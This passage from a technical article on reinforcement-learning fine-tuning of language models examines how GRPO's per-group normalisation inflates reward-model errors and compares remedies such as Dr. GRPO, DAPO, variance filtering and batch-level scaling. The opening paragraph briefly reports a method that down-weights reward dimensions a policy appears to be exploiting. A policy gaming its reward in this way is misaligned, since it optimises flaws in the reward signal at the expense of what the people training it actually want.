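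Pairwise models have also done well in training on text. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct using a version of the General Preference Model that compares responses along several dimensions. The trained policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same preference data. But they also calculated a separate advantage for each dimension and reduced the weight of any dimension the policy seemed to be exploiting, so the result doesn't show how much the pairwise comparisons contributed. Their method also divides each dimension's scores by their spread, so a dimension on which the responses barely differ can still have a large effect.

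### Skipping prompts and sharing one scale

Developers can also avoid the amplification without replacing the reward model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares two modifications of GRPO. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. DAPO skips groups whose scores are all equal. This works well for right-or-wrong marks, where it removes prompts that the policy always or never gets right. But a reward model's scores are almost never exactly equal, so DAPO would still train on nearly every group with close scores.

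*RAGEN-2* proposes a filter that also works with continuous scores. At each step, it ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps them in order, starting with the highest, until they account for a chosen share of the total. If four prompts have variances of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and the share is 90%, it keeps the first three. The researchers report that the filter consistently improved results on planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming.

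High variance in a reward model's scores is only a rough guide to which prompts are informative. If the model's errors are about equally large on every prompt, a wide spread of scores means the responses vary a lot in quality. But if the model is erratic on some prompts, a filter that keeps high-variance prompts will favour those. The filter also discards prompts where the model ranks the responses correctly but scores them too closely together.

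A gentler option is to subtract each group's average but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that each prompt's share of the total squared advantage then equals its share of the reward variance. If a prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the batch's is 1, the prompt gets advantages of about 0.01, so errors in its scores can have little effect on training.

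In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) sort users into groups with similar preferences. From each new score, they subtract the average of all past scores for the user's group, then divide by the standard deviation of those past scores. This avoids inflating small differences, but it doesn't remove an offset shared by all responses to a prompt. If the past average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, four responses that score between 2.00 and 2.03 all get advantages of about 2. Raising the probability of every sampled response has no effect on average, but it makes each update noisier. On a film recommendation task, the method chose the right film 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for GRPO. The rewards there came from correct answers and formatting, so the test doesn't show how the method handles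 a reward model's errors.

### When small differences should be amplified

Razin and colleagues found that low reward variance slows training, while Li and colleagues got better results by not enlarging small differences between scores. These findings are compatible because scores can be close together for different reasons.

| Why the scores are close | Without dividing by the group's spread | With the division |
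|---|---|---|
| The ranking is right but the scale is narrow | The policy learns the right thing slowly | The policy learns the right thing at normal speed |
| The responses are about equally good | The policy barely changes, as it should | Errors in the scores move the policy |
| The reward model misses a real difference | The policy barely changes | Errors in the scores move the policy |

The compressed version of ArmoRM belongs in the top row. Its small differences contained no errors by the experiment's standard, so enlarging them could only have helped. Athene-RM-8B is an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences, and many of its small differences probably belong in the other rows. Training depends on how much true quality varies relative to the size of the errors, which neither the raw variance nor the advantages after division measure.

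This also explains why Razin and colleagues don't recommend simply multiplying the scores. Doing so enlarges the whole gradient, including its errors, and it didn't change their results in preliminary experiments. They suggest training reward models with a larger margin instead, but that can enlarge the errors too.

Dividing the scores by one spread for the whole batch seems the safer default. It corrects a scale that is too narrow everywhere without giving every near tie the weight of a clear difference. However, the language model still learns slowly from prompts where the reward model is accurate but its scores are unusually close together.

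To find out whether small score differences deserve more weight, a developer can sample pairs of the policy's responses with close scores and ask people which response is better. If people choose the higher-scored one about half the time, the differences are not worth amplifying. If they choose it 65% of the time, about 45 pairs are enough to put the result two standard errors above chance. The test needs repeating during training because the policy's responses change and the reward model may be less accurate on the new ones.
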